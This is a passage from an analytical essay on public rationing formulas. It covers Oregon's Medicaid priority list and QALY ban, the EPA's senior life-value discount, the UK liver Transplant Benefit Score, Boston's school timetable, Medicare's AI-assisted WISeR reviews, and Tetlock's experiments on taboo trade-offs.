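The two explanations overlap, because Eddy also said that Oregon's survey had left out the rule of rescue. He proposed asking people how much they value knowing that others will get life-saving care. He and Hadorn agreed that people care about rescue but disagreed about whether a formula could include it as one more benefit.

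The −0.08 shows that the public never saw a sound cost-effectiveness ranking, so we can't infer from its anger in 1990 how it would have received one. To find out, someone would have to rebuild the list with accurate costs and outcomes and narrower categories, then show it to people along with the trade-offs, such as treating 105 teeth instead of performing one operation. Eddy would be right if most of the objections disappeared, and Hadorn would be right if people still moved the life-saving treatments up, knowing that total health would fall. Oregon never tried this, though the psychologist Jonathan Baron has done laboratory studies of the urge to revise such rankings.

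### The federal refusal

Oregon needed federal permission to run Medicaid this way, so the argument moved to Washington. Al Gore, then a senator, called the plan "a declaration of unconditional surrender". The Children's Defense Fund and the American Academy of Pediatrics condemned it. Bodenheimer found the outrage puzzling at first, because Oregon was insuring more people, while other states had "axed thousands of families from Medicaid" with little fuss. He concluded that Oregon differed from those states because its list rationed care openly.

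Some critics had a different complaint, which would have applied even if the list had been secret. Budetti objected in *Medicaid Rationing in Oregon* that mothers and children already on Medicaid would lose benefits so that other people could join. The plan at first exempted elderly, blind and disabled people, so poor families would bear the whole cost of the expansion. According to The American Prospect, the exempt groups accounted for more than 70% of Medicaid spending. The legislature voted in 1991 to include them later.

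On 3 August 1992 Louis Sullivan, the federal health secretary, refused to approve the plan. The Americans with Disabilities Act had taken effect the month before. His department found considerable evidence that the list valued the life of a disabled person less than that of a person without a disability. It objected above all to the telephone survey, which in its view "quantifies stereotypic assumptions about persons with disabilities". People without a particular disability tend to think life with it is worse than people who have it do. The department cited Hadorn for this point, and Oregon's own commission had noticed the same pattern in its survey.

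Oregon's lawyers replied that the survey had made only a limited difference. The department answered with the state's own statistics, which showed that if the commission had replaced every survey value with a constant 0.5, more than 120 treatments would have moved at least 30 places, and one would have moved 161. The department also objected that Oregon would pay for liver transplants for nonalcoholic cirrhosis, at line 366, but not for alcoholic cirrhosis, at line 690. It saw no medical evidence that transplants worked for one group and not for the other.

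Bodenheimer calls these grounds "somewhat questionable". Some Oregonians suspected that President George H. W. Bush, who was running for re-election, feared being known as the "rationing president". Sullivan said that many disability groups had written to him in protest and that Oregon would certainly have been sued.

Asking people who live with each condition to rate it would only partly answer the objection to the survey, because any weight below 1 still makes saving a disabled person count for less. Also, if wheelchair users rate their lives close to full health, a treatment that lets them walk again will earn few QALYs and rank low.

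Removing quality of life from the ranking also has a disadvantage for disabled people. Robert Kaplan, who developed the scale Oregon used, was angry about the decision. Baker explains that without such a measure, the list undervalues treatments that improve a disabled person's life without saving it or curing the disability.

### The revised list

The commissioners did not believe their method was biased, but they dropped the survey to get the plan approved. They made a new list based on the chance of death or disability with and without treatment. Bodenheimer reports that 85% of the items ranked almost the same as before. The Clinton administration approved the plan in March 1993, and it began on 1 February 1994.

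If the order hardly changed, the survey can't have mattered much to the earlier list as a whole, although it mattered a lot for some treatments. The Office of Technology Assessment had already found that net benefit had surprisingly little effect on the final ranks. DiPrete and Coffman add that the commissioners relied more on their own judgment because federal lawyers had ruled out most measures of health outcomes. Disability groups had been able to object to the survey weights because Oregon had published them, but nobody could inspect how much weight each commissioner privately gave to different considerations.

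### Why the anger faded

By 1997 Bodenheimer found that serious complaints about the list were rare and the plan was popular. The plan had added more than 100,000 people to Medicaid. It also covered dental care and organ transplants, which the state had previously refused, so on balance it expanded benefits.

The list also kept less care from patients than it appeared to. Most treatments below the funding line did little good. Medicaid always paid for the visits and tests needed for a diagnosis, and doctors sometimes chose a diagnosis above the line for a patient whose illness was below it. Most important, 87% of patients belonged to health plans that received a fixed payment per person and were free to provide treatments below the line. One of these plans approved a $75,000 bone-marrow transplant for a nine-year-old with a brain tumour, although the treatment was unproven and below the line.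 The transplant was similar to the treatment Medicaid had refused Coby Howard.

According to *Blindly applying cost effectiveness to coverage decisions is dumb*, a post on the health policy blog The Incidental Economist, the political scientist Jonathan Oberlander and colleagues put the savings from Oregon's ranking at only about 2%. They found that Oregon excluded very few services and covered more than it had before.

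The federal government helped keep cuts small by limiting how far the legislature could move the coverage cutoff. In 1997 the legislature wanted to cut seven lines from the list and got permission for three. When a recession came, the state made it harder for people to stay on Medicaid, which the list was supposed to prevent. According to Perry and Hotze, in 2003 it imposed or raised premiums and charges for care for the adults that the plan had added. Their number fell from 104,000 in 2002 to 49,000.

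DiPrete and Coffman, who worked for the programme, claim that public support never weakened and that no provider or patient ever questioned the list's integrity. The record of the early 1990s contradicts them. Still, the list stayed in use for more than three decades under an open process, in which the commission published its rankings, heard from the public and revised the order every two years. People may have accepted the list because of this process, as Daniels and Sabin would hope, or because it seldom refused them anything they badly wanted. We can't tell from Oregon's history which explanation is right, because the state never combined an open process with severe cuts to treatment, and no other state adopted a list to compare it with.

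### A second formula

The commission returned to a formula in 2008. The Oregon Health Authority's *Prioritization Methodology* (2013) describes the formula. Commissioners put each treatment into one of nine categories, with weights from 100 for maternity and newborn care down to 1 for care that makes little difference. They then score the treatment's effects on the patient's health and suffering and on other people, with extra points if the condition affects vulnerable groups. To get the total, they multiply the sum of those scores by the category weight, the treatment's effectiveness, and how often patients need the service. They use cost only to break ties. Treatment for schizophrenia gets 75 × 16 × 3 × 1 = 3,600 points, and treatment for a mild sprain gets 5 × 2 × 2 × 0.1 = 2.

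The commissioners had to move fewer than 5% of the lines by hand. The agency says they had moved over 70% under the earlier method, far more than the staff estimated in 1991. The drop shows that officials will leave a formula's results alone if the formula contains their own view of what matters, which is roughly what Eddy had recommended. It doesn't show that the new formula is more accurate, because the commissioners chose the weights themselves, so the results should match their judgments.

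The new order is less favourable to rescue. Appendectomy is now in the sixth category, with a weight of 40, while prevention has a weight of 95. On Hadorn's account, this should have caused trouble. But DiPrete and Coffman expected the set of unfunded treatments to stay virtually the same, so appendectomies would still be funded, and it is easier to accept prevention ranking above rescue when the state pays for both.

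### The ban on QALYs

The disability objection returned in 2024, when the legislature passed Senate Bill 1508, which prohibits the state from using QALYs and similar measures to decide what Medicaid covers. Meghan Moyer of Disability Rights Oregon told legislators that QALYs rely on asking the general public to rate lives such as those of people with autism, and that they have "no scientific value whatsoever". The Lund Report, an Oregon health news site, found virtually no opposition to the bill (*Bill targets health care cost-control measure critics call discriminatory*, 2024).

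Critics of such bans worry about drug prices. Leah Rand, a researcher at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, told The Lund Report that states can use measures such as QALYs to bargain with drug companies and spend the savings on covering more people or more care. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that a similar federal ban would cost Medicaid an extra $505 million through 2033. The drug industry has lobbied against QALYs elsewhere, but its main trade group said it took no position on the Oregon bill.

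The use of QALYs had nearly ended before the ban. Jason Gingerich, director of the Health Evidence Review Commission, which took over the list in 2011, said that his staff had found just over 30 references to QALYs since 2017 and called them "a small factor". In *Changes to HERC statute*, a presentation to the commission, Gingerich (2024) reported that QALYs had supported wider coverage in most of the recent cases. Patients could therefore lose coverage of some treatments because of the ban, although a measure that helps most patients can still be unfair to disabled ones. Under the new law, staff remove QALYs from the studies they give the commission, and an advisory panel with a majority of disabled members reviews the commission's work on behalf of disabled people.

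### The end of the funding line

When the federal government renewed Oregon's permission in 2022, it ordered the state to stop using the list to limit benefits by 1 January 2027. In January 2026 it confirmed that Oregon could no longer deny treatment because of "the ranked position of a treatment-condition pair relative to the funding line", as the Oregon Health Authority (2026) told legislators in a letter that February.

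The list will remain in use as a guide to which treatments are medically necessary. According to the Oregon Health Authority's *Notice of Intent* (2026), a draft plan for the change, the list has 641 lines, of which the state was funding 470. The commission reviewed the rest in 2025 to see which of them patients needed. On its *Oregon Health Plan (OHP) Benefit Update Project* web page, the agency promises that nobody will lose benefits and that Medicaid will start to cover conditions such as tension headaches and fibromyalgia. It expects the additions to raise its payments to health plans by only 0.7%, which again suggests that the funding line was saving little.

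Oregon has not settled what the law should say about the new list. The agency asked the legislature for a narrow bill, House Bill 4003, to align state law with the federal order, and warned that without it the state and its health plans would face legal risks when patients appealed. The bill did not pass in the 2026 session, so the agency went ahead through its own rules and contracts. It promised to keep the commission and its public meetings, and to study whether the list should have a region for treatments that are not medically necessary. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 paid for much of the later expansion in health coverage, so supporters of the old system overstated the list's role when they told legislators in 2025, in *Oregon's Prioritized List*, that the list had allowed 97% of Oregonians to have coverage.

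The change also affects what the state tells patients when it refuses to cover a treatment. The agency acknowledges that it refused some treatments below the line for lack of funds, even though they met its definition of medical necessity. Under the new system, the state has to base a refusal on a medical judgment or on the limits of the benefit package, and it no longer has to say that it preferred to spend the money on someone else.

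Oregon is still short of money for Medicaid. The Oregon Health Authority's *New Federal Rules and Upcoming Changes to the Oregon Health Plan* (2026) puts the state's loss of federal Medicaid funding at around $12 billion over ten years. In July, KLCC's *Oregon eyes $421 million in Medicaid cuts* (2026) reported that the state was considering fewer benefits and limits on treatments. From January, the state will have to choose such cuts without a funding line.

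## Case histories: formulas and algorithms that met public opposition

Oregon kept its list for more than thirty years, partly because the commissioners could move any treatment whose rank seemed wrong. Other public bodies have used formulas that were harder to adjust. Some dropped them soon after the people who stood to lose from them complained, while others kept them through years of criticism.

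### The EPA's discount for older people

In 2002 the EPA estimated the benefits of Clear Skies, President George W. Bush's plan to reduce pollution from power stations. Its main estimate was that the plan would prevent 7,900 deaths a year by 2010, 6,000 of them among people aged 65 and over (Kniesner and Viscusi, *A Tale of the Tails*, 2024).

The agency also published an alternative calculation that valued a younger adult's life at $3.7 million and an older person's at $2.3 million, or 37% less. Accounts differ on whether the lower value began at 65 or 70. Kniesner and Viscusi calculate that preventing the 6,000 deaths is worth $36.6 billion at the EPA's standard value of $6.1 million per life. Cutting that value by 37% reduces the figure to $23.1 billion and the plan's total benefit from $48.2 billion to $34.7 billion.

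Older people would have been harmed only indirectly. A smaller benefit makes a strict rule harder to justify, and a weaker rule would expose everyone to more pollution. Most of the extra deaths would be among older people.

The EPA had not planned to consult anyone about the discount, but opponents attacked it at hearings held for the agency's Aging Initiative, which it had started to study how pollution harms older people. The hearings took place in six cities in April and May 2003 (EPA, *Public Listening Sessions*). According to the Los Angeles Times' *Placing Lower Value on Senior Lives Stirs Anger*, demonstrators at the Los Angeles hearing wore stickers that read "Senior Discount, 37% Off". A 67-year-old activist, who had brought his 87-year-old mother in her wheelchair, asked what family would "put a price on the life of a grandparent". *Is the Price Right?* (Herz-Roiphe, 2010) recounts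 that protesters had turned up at all five earlier hearings before Christine Todd Whitman, the head of the EPA, arrived at the last one in Baltimore on 7 May.

John Graham, who oversaw regulation at the White House budget office and had promoted the method, replied that the government gave older people's time a higher value. In recent rules, a year of life counted as $273,000 for people over 65 and $172,000 for everyone else. This was true, but it didn't answer the complaint, because older people have fewer years left. Kniesner and Viscusi put remaining life expectancy at about 39 years for a 40-year-old and 11.6 years for a 75-year-old. Simple multiplication values the 40-year-old's life at 39 × $172,000 = $6.7 million and the 75-year-old's at 11.6 × $273,000 = $3.2 million, less than half as much.

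The government dropped the discount in May 2003. The budget office told agencies not to adjust the value of a statistical life for age. Its reason, as quoted by EPA, was that the evidence on age was mixed. The protesters would presumably have objected even if the evidence had been strong, but officials conceded only that the research was uncertain, which left room for the adjustment to return.

### Do older people value safety less?

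Kniesner and Viscusi report estimates of the value of a statistical life based on the extra pay that workers get for dangerous jobs. In 2022 dollars, the value is $6.1 million at age 18, rises to $14.3 million at 46 and falls to $9.4 million at 62. The curve roughly follows income over a working life. It gives some support to a lower value for people in their sixties than for people in their forties, but more support to a lower value for teenagers, which nobody at the EPA proposed. The estimates also stop at 62, below the age at which the discount began.

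Surveys can reach older people. Kniesner and Viscusi describe one about treatments that reduce the risk of dying from asthma. The implied value stayed between $6 million and $10 million from age 23 to 75, then dropped to $4.9 million at 85 and $2.3 million at 92. This suggests that the value falls much later in life than the EPA assumed. The EPA had taken its 37% figure from a British survey that produced a range of estimates, some not statistically significant, and incomes are lower in Britain than in the United States.

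Better data would not settle whether a regulator should use the curve. A young worker may accept a risk for little extra pay because she is short of money, which is a poor reason to protect her less. Kniesner and Viscusi favour one average value for all ages in most cases, with an exception for measures that extend life very briefly.

Age adjustment came back in 2022, in research on the costs of climate change that the EPA adopted the following year. Deaths from heat are concentrated among people over 65. As Kniesner and Viscusi reconstruct the method, it divides the average value of a statistical life, $12.6 million, by the remaining life expectancy of a person of about 40, which is 38.6 years. That gives about $326,000 a year. It then multiplies this figure by the years that each person has left:

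| Age | Value under the climate method | Compared with the average |
|---|---|---|
| Birth | $24.8 million | 97% higher |
| 20 | $18.6 million | 48% higher |
| 40 | $12.6 million | The same |
| 60 | $7.2 million | 43% lower |
| 70 | $4.8 million | 62% lower |
| 80 | $2.8 million | 78% lower |

From age 60 onward, these reductions are larger than the one that prompted the stickers. Yet Kniesner and Viscusi, who criticise the method at length, mention no protests against it. One likely reason is that the adjustment is hard to find. It is a step in calculating the damage from a tonne of greenhouse gas, and no published rule listed the monetary value of a pensioner's life next to the value for everyone else.

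Presentation may also matter. In 2023 the Consumer Product Safety Commission proposed valuing a child's life at $23.2 million and an adult's at $11.6 million. It could have described the same numbers as a 50% discount for adults. The commission had already doubled the value of a child's life when analyzing a rule on window-blind cords, which can strangle children. Even with the doubled value, the rule's costs exceeded its benefits, but the commission issued it anyway, as the law allows.

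Global health researchers had a similar dispute over the Global Burden of Disease study, which adds up the years of healthy life lost to each disease worldwide. Early versions gave a year in young adulthood more weight than a year in childhood or old age. The revision published in 2012 removed these age weights after long criticism.

### How the British liver score works

Until 2018, a liver from a British donor usually went first to the transplant centre for the donor's region, where doctors tended to give it to their sickest suitable patient. In March 2018 NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs organ donation, began offering most livers from donors declared dead by brain-stem criteria to named patients anywhere in the country. Its *National Liver Offering Scheme* gives two aims: more years of life from the available livers and fewer deaths on the waiting list. Each centre still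 allocates livers from donors whose hearts had stopped, under the old rules.

The new scheme ranks most patients by the Transplant Benefit Score. When a liver becomes available, the computer makes three calculations for each suitable patient:

1. It predicts how long the patient would live without a transplant, counting only the next five years.
2. It predicts how long the patient would live with this particular liver, again counting only the next five years.
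3. It subtracts the first figure from the second.

The patient with the largest difference gets the first offer. A patient who would die today without the liver and is certain to survive five years with it would score 1,826, about the number of days in five years. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), which contains the current rules, lists 16 patient characteristics used in the predictions, including age, blood chemistry and tumour size, and 6 donor characteristics.

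The designers compared this rule with three others by simulating what would have happened to 1,287 patients and 629 donated livers in 2013. NHS Blood and Transplant's *The new National Liver Offering Scheme*, a presentation for transplant staff, gives the results:

| Rule | Patients who died or became too ill | Years of life for all patients |
|---|---|---|
| Existing regional scheme | 93 | 4,581 |
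| Need: shortest predicted survival without a transplant | 48 | 5,187 |
| Utility: longest predicted survival after a transplant | 95 | 4,779 |
| Benefit: largest difference between the two | 48 | 5,262 |

The service chose the benefit rule, which performed best. But ranking patients by need alone prevented just as many deaths and achieved 89% of the gain in years of life. The designers accepted a much more complicated rule to gain the remaining 75 years of life, spread across 1,287 people.

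### How a five-year limit affects the young

The service chose five years because it lacked longer-term data when it designed the score. This limit can change which of two patients ranks higher. Suppose a 30-year-old and a 65-year-old need the same liver and, for simplicity, that we know exactly how long each would live.

| | Age 30 | Age 65 |
|---|---|---|
| Survival without a transplant | 2 years | 1 year |
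| Survival with a transplant | 30 years | 12 years |
| True gain | 28 years | 11 years |
| Gain within five years | 5 − 2 = 3 years | 5 − 1 = 4 years |

The younger patient would gain 17 more years than the older one, but the score puts the older patient first. Extending the limit to ten years would not change the order, because the younger patient's gain would then count as 8 years and the older patient's as 9. The younger patient ranks first only if the limit is longer than 13 years. As long as both patients would outlive the limit after a transplant, the second calculation gives them the same number, so the liver goes to whoever would die sooner without it.

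Predictions for real patients show much the same pattern. In a 2024 modelling study quoted in PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), doctors in Edinburgh applied the score to 1,808 patients who were ill enough for the waiting list. Patients aged 60 and over were no sicker than those aged 25 to 49 on the standard British measure of liver disease, but their median score was 1,317, against 706 for the younger group. Predicted survival after a transplant was almost the same, at 1,599 days for the older patients and 1,573 for the younger ones. Nearly the whole gap in scores came from predicted survival without a transplant, which was 263 days for the older group and 861 for the younger.

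A longer limit would therefore remove only one of the two reasons the young are at a disadvantage. The other is the prediction that younger patients can wait. If that prediction is right, a scheme to prevent deaths on the waiting list should give older patients some priority. But the prediction is based on records of people who waited under the old rules, when doctors often gave livers to the sickest first, and the Edinburgh doctors warned that biases in such records might make it inaccurate.

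It is also uncertain how much a longer limit would favour the young. *Impact of Diverse Clinical Characteristics on Survival Benefit of Liver Transplantation* compares patients who received a transplant with those who did not. The average gain in survival was 4.9 years at ages 18 to 29, 6.4 years at 30 to 49, 6.3 years at 50 to 69 and 3.7 years at 70 and over. These averages cover only a fixed period, so they leave out some of what the youngest patients gain. Still, they give little reason to expect that a 35-year-old would always rank ahead of a 60-year-old.

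### What patients said, and what happened to them

Narayanan, Wang and colleagues argue in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* that some younger patients seem unable to get a liver however ill they are. TechInformed's *Calls to tweak NHS liver transplant algorithm following longer waits* cites a BBC report that younger patients were waiting 156 days longer on average than patients over 60. Narayanan and colleagues' claim can hold only for livers that the algorithm allocates. Since 2018, transplant centres have themselves allocated the livers used in about a quarter of British transplants from dead donors, and patients at immediate risk of death are on a separate list that has priority over everyone else.

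In April 2025, seven patient charities sent a joint response to an official review of the scheme. They accepted that fewer people had died waiting, but their objections included the five-year limit and the weight the score gives to age. They also said that nobody had explained clearly how much each variable counts, and they wanted the score to include quality of life. One patient waited more than three years and by the second year was too ill to do anything but nap on the sofa, which the patient called "existing" rather than living. Another, who was 27 at the time of the transplant, had made a plan to end their life.

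Patients like these are a problem for any rule based on survival. Primary sclerosing cholangitis, a bile duct disease often diagnosed in people's twenties or thirties, can make life miserable for years without putting patients close to death. A utilitarian who cared about QALYs would have some sympathy with their complaint, because the score counts a year of illness as a full year. Adding quality of life to the score might therefore increase total welfare as well as make the scheme easier to accept. It would also bring back the problem Oregon had with its telephone survey, since somebody would have to decide how bad each condition is.

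The scheme's results were best at the start. Allen, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, who include statisticians at NHS Blood and Transplant, found that deaths on the waiting list fell significantly in the first two years and that patients lived longer after joining it. Later figures are in NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, which covers adults on the ordinary waiting list:

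| Year of joining the list (from March, or from 2018 under the new scheme) | Transplant within a year | Died or became too ill within a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2014–15 | 65% | 11% |
| 2015–16 | 67% | 10% |
| 2016–17 | 71% | 11% |
| 2018–19 | 74% | 6% |
| 2019–20 | 70% | 8% |
| 2020–21 | 61% | 12% |
| 2021–22 | 59% | 9% |
| 2022–23 | 60% | 9% |
| 2023–24 | 61% | 8% |

The pandemic disrupted transplants in 2020 and 2021, but the share of patients who get a liver within a year has not recovered. Deaths are still slightly below their earlier level. This comparison can't separate the effect of the score from changes in the number of donors or in the patients doctors put on the list, but it does show that an evaluation of the first two years alone is too favourable. Survival in the year after a transplant has not changed significantly, so the scheme does not seem to have wasted livers on patients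 who were too ill to benefit.

The service has altered the scheme several times, with much less publicity than the launch received. In September 2019, an update to the kidney and pancreas schemes introduced an untested change that affected which liver patients appeared as named candidates, and staff took eight days to remove it. In October 2022, the service updated the estimates behind the score. The following May, it stopped counting whether a patient was in hospital. It also increased, from 3% to 10%, the share of livers at this stage that a random draw reserves for patients with unusual conditions, whose need the score measures badly. Those patients receive the livers in order of waiting time.

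For the official review, the service asked patients for their views with help from the British Liver Trust, a charity, which published the appeal *Your voice matters* (2025). The review's draft report recommended replacing the score with a simpler one based on need, according to PSC Support's September 2025 response, *NLOS*. The new score would consider more than the risk of death, and might include quality of life. Age would no longer count as an unadjusted variable. Patients would be able to appeal, and there would be a tool for calculating scores.

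In the simulation, ranking by need lost only 75 years of life out of 5,262, so the simpler rule might not sacrifice much. But it would not necessarily help the young, because it would put older patients first if the computer predicted that they would die sooner. That is presumably why the draft treats age separately. Adding quality of life could mean losing some of the lives saved in the simulation.

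Manas (2025), in *Medical Director Bulletin*, told transplant staff that winter that the review was complete and the service had moved on to implementing it. Ian Rowe, one of the two people leading the work, helped write the Edinburgh study. The allocation policy that took effect in October 2025 still used the Transplant Benefit Score. PSC Support complained that, for more than five years, the service had failed to make some changes it had agreed to. A slow computer system can therefore keep a rule in force after the people who run it no longer defend it.

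### Boston's school timetable

Boston buses many of its pupils and saves money by using each bus for several schools, so the schools have to start at different times. For decades many of the city's high schools began at about 7:30 a.m., although doctors advise later starts because teenagers tend to fall asleep late.

In 2017 the school district asked three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Dimitris Bertsimas, Arthur Delarue and Sébastien Martin, to find a better timetable. The district wanted high schools to start later and young children, some of whom got out after four in the afternoon, to finish earlier. It also wanted to distribute the popular times fairly and keep transport costs low. These goals conflict, so officials had to say how much each one mattered. The researchers' program then changed some schools' times, estimated the bus routes each new timetable would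 need, and kept the changes that improved the overall result.

The new timetable was predicted to raise the share of secondary pupils starting at 8 a.m. or later from 27% to 94%, and to cut the share of elementary pupils finishing after 4 p.m. from 33% to 15%. It would also largely end a disparity in the old timetable, which had given white pupils a disproportionate share of the popular times.

The city's School Committee unanimously approved the new policy in December 2017, and the district then published a start time for each school. More than four-fifths of the schools would change. Because the number of buses was limited, starting teenagers later meant starting other students earlier, and many elementary schools would begin at around 7:15 and finish in the early afternoon. Parents would have to rearrange their jobs or pay for several more hours of childcare. Thousands signed a petition,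 and angry parents filled a committee meeting. Civil-rights groups said the change would be hardest on low-paid workers with fixed shifts. Some of the plan's defenders answered that better-off families were protecting an advantage. Before Christmas, Superintendent Tommy Chang announced that the new times would not take effect the next autumn.

Both sides may have been right about fairness, because a timetable can distribute popular start times equally across racial groups and still do most harm to families who can't adapt. The program could compare start times, but it had no information on which parents could leave work at one o'clock. The district had asked families about their general preferences, but wanting teenagers to sleep longer does not mean agreeing to a 7:15 start for your own six-year-old. Families could judge the trade-off only when they saw their own school's time, which was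 after the committee had voted.

The episode also weakens the idea that people simply dislike decisions made by computer. The same researchers had already redesigned Boston's bus routes for the existing timetable. The district kept those routes, which removed about 50 buses and saved some $5 million a year. Both projects used similar mathematics, but parents had to change much less for the new routes.

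### Medicare's WISeR programme

Medicare, the American health programme for people over 65 and some disabled people, has traditionally paid for most treatment without requiring doctors to get approval first. In January 2026 the government began an experiment called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. It covers a short list of treatments that officials consider open to overuse or fraud, such as skin substitutes for wounds, implanted nerve stimulators and keyhole surgery for arthritic knees. Doctors can request approval in advance, and if they don't, reviewers examine the claim before Medicare pays it.

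One private company in each state carries out the reviews with the help of AI. The government pays each company a share of the spending that its reviews prevent, adjusted for the quality of its work. Critics attacked this payment arrangement most. Wrongly refusing a useful operation saves the government as much as refusing a useless one, so only the quality adjustments, audits and appeals give a company a reason to avoid wrongful refusals.

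Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to traditional Medicare, had already made people suspicious. Its insurers received about 50 million requests for approval in 2023 and refused roughly 6% of them, according to the health research organisation KFF. Patients and doctors appealed only about 12% of the refusals, but more than 80% of those appeals succeeded. These figures suggest that many patients went without treatment that an appeal would have secured. They don't show that 80% of all refusals were wrong, because the cases people appeal are probably stronger than average.

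The government defended WISeR by saying that it does not change what Medicare covers. Only a licensed clinician may refuse a request, the programme excludes emergencies, and doctors may resubmit a request as often as they like. Officials also cited an estimate that Medicare had spent up to $5.8 billion in 2022 on services with little or no benefit. They had a good case on skin substitutes, where annual spending had risen from about $250 million to more than $10 billion in five years.

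Members of both parties in Congress objected, and in September 2025 the House Appropriations Committee voted to deny the programme funding. It still began on schedule and is planned to run until the end of 2031.

WISeR resembles a QALY ranking less than the other cases do. Nobody has published how much health Medicare will give up to save a given sum, and in principle it should give up none, because the reviewers are supposed to refuse only treatment that Medicare should not cover. The trade-off arises from errors, because a stricter reviewer stops more waste but also delays or refuses more treatment that patients need. Whoever sets the companies' payment influences how strict they will be. The clinician's signature is a safeguard only if she has the time and the incentive to disagree with the software. To judge the programme, the public would need to know how often its refusals are wrong,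 not just how many there are.

### Who complained, and what nobody hears about

The opponents in these cases already belonged to groups, such as pensioners' organisations, patient charities and parents at the same school, or had doctors and members of Congress to speak for them. The people who stood to gain were harder to find. A teenager who might have slept another hour had little reason to go to a committee meeting, and a patient who is alive because of the liver score can't know it. A formula that helps many people slightly and hurts a few badly therefore tends to look less popular than it is.

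Officials responded fastest where backing down was easy. Boston could keep its old timetable, and the EPA could go back to using one value for all ages. NHS Blood and Transplant could not back down in the same way, because every liver has to go to somebody and more people had died under the old scheme. It adjusted the score instead, and took seven years to get to the point of replacing the score.

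These four disputes are well known because people fought over them, so they don't show that the public usually rejects formulas. Boston's bus routes attracted far less attention than its timetable, and the EPA's second age adjustment far less than its first. Governments use thousands of other rules to set priorities among people, and most get no press coverage. Some may have public support, while others may survive only because the people they disadvantage haven't found out, as happened for a time with younger liver patients.

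A better test would be to list every decision of one kind, such as all the changes that transplant services in several countries made to their allocation rules over twenty years, and count how many met serious opposition. Researchers could then check whether openness, the size of the losses or the use of a computer made opposition more likely. This would measure only the reactions of people who knew about the change, so researchers would have to explain the rule to other people to learn how they would react.

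## Experiments on how people react to weighing lives against costs

Vignette experiments can show how people would react to a trade-off they might otherwise never hear about. Each participant reads a short case whose details the researchers vary at random. For example, one group might read that a company weighed deaths against the price of a repair, while another reads the same story without that detail. If the first group is much angrier, the weighing is probably the reason.

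### The hospital director

The psychologist Philip Tetlock has studied "sacred" values, which a community treats as beyond comparison with ordinary goods such as money. Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000), in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, sum up their theory in the phrase "to compare is to destroy". In their view, someone who works out what a friendship is worth in dollars has already failed as a friend, whatever the figure. They predicted that people would condemn an official for merely considering trading a sacred value for money, and more strongly the longer he considered it.

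They tested this on 228 people, who read about Robert, a director at a large hospital. In half of the versions, Robert could spend $1 million on a liver transplant for Johnny, a five-year-old boy, or on things like better equipment and salaries that would attract good doctors. This is a taboo trade-off because it sets a life against money. In the other versions, Robert had one liver for two equally sick boys, which is a tragic trade-off because it sets one life against another. The versions also differed in whether Robert found the decision easy and made it quickly, or found it very difficult and thought about it for a long time.

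After learning what Robert chose, participants rated him. The outrage score combined ratings such as "foolish", "immoral" and "disgusted". The punishment score combined ratings of the wish to dismiss him, punish him or end a friendship with him. Both scores run from 1 to 7.

| Robert's choice | Outrage, quick decision | Outrage, long thought | Punishment, quick decision | Punishment, long thought |
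|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saves Johnny, not the money | 1.51 | 3.43 | 1.66 | 3.13 |
| Keeps the money for the hospital | 5.14 | 5.71 | 3.35 | 4.13 |
| Saves Johnny, not the other boy | 4.43 | 3.05 | 3.29 | 1.92 |
| Saves the other boy | 4.31 | 3.33 | 3.37 | 2.24 |

Thinking for a long time made Robert look better when he had to choose which of two boys would get a liver, whichever boy he saved. It made him look worse when he had to choose between saving Johnny and keeping the money, especially if he saved Johnny. Participants wanted to punish him almost as much for saving Johnny after long thought (3.13) as for quickly refusing to (3.35). Their outrage still depended more on his choice than on how long he took, averaging 5.41 when he kept the money and 2.45 when he saved Johnny.

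This is awkward for a health service, which is supposed to consider expensive treatments carefully. Daniels and Sabin want officials to deliberate and publish their reasons, but people in this experiment thought less of an official who deliberated. However, the official, Robert, had no committee or published criteria, and he gave no reasons. The experiment also can't separate the effect of time from the effect of difficulty, because the quick decision was always the easy one.

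The taboo version also leaves out the other patients whom better equipment and better doctors would presumably save. If participants had read that the $1 million would save three other children, they would have faced a choice between lives and might have respected Robert for agonising over it.

People also differ in what they consider taboo. In a separate experiment, Tetlock and colleagues recruited 127 students from campus political groups and asked them about buying and selling things like organs, votes and adoption rights. Conservatives, liberals and socialists were outraged, but libertarians hardly minded. The gap was large, though the groups were small, with only 12 libertarians.

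### Describing the same trade differently

If people's reaction to a trade depends on how they classify it, describing the trade differently should change the reaction. Tetlock (2003) reviewed the research in *Thinking the unthinkable* and concluded that people often go along with a taboo trade when someone presents it as routine or tragic. He described moral boundaries as "alternately punitively rigid and forgivingly flexible".

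McGraw, Schwartz and Tetlock (2012), in *From the Commercial to the Communal*, found a similar pattern in business. People were outraged when a drug company raised the price of a successful medicine to recover losses on another, but hardly objected when a software company did the same. Participants were also upset by a church that outsourced prayers to India, but less so when the church explained that everyone belongs to God's community and that Indian and American priests are equals.

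Adding money to a deal can backfire. Scientific American's *The Psychology of the Taboo Trade-Off* describes a study of possible deals over Iran's nuclear programme. Participants who considered the programme sacred were angrier about a deal when it included a $40 billion payment to Iran.

The obvious way for a health service to reframe the choice is to say that money spent on one patient is no longer available to treat others. If the budget is fixed, this is true, and it gives people information that Robert's story left out. The same words would be misleading from a company that keeps the savings as profit. So people who accept a decision after reframing may understand the trade-off better, or somebody may have hidden it from them. To tell which, researchers would have to check where participants believed the money went.

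### Jurors and the price of a life

In 1999, a Los Angeles jury ordered General Motors to pay $4.8 billion in punitive damages, on top of compensation, after passengers were badly burned in a Chevrolet Malibu. It was the largest jury award against a carmaker that had weighed safety costs against deaths. The company had calculated that moving the fuel tank would prevent deaths worth about $2.40 per car, while the plaintiffs put the cost of the change at $8.59. One juror told reporters, "We're just like numbers, I feel, to them."

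Viscusi (2015), in *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions*, points out that General Motors had valued a life far too low. At $7 million per life, a typical estimate by economists around the time of the trial, the benefit of moving the tank would have been $77 per car, and the company should have moved it. This leaves open whether a jury would have been more lenient if the company had used a higher value.

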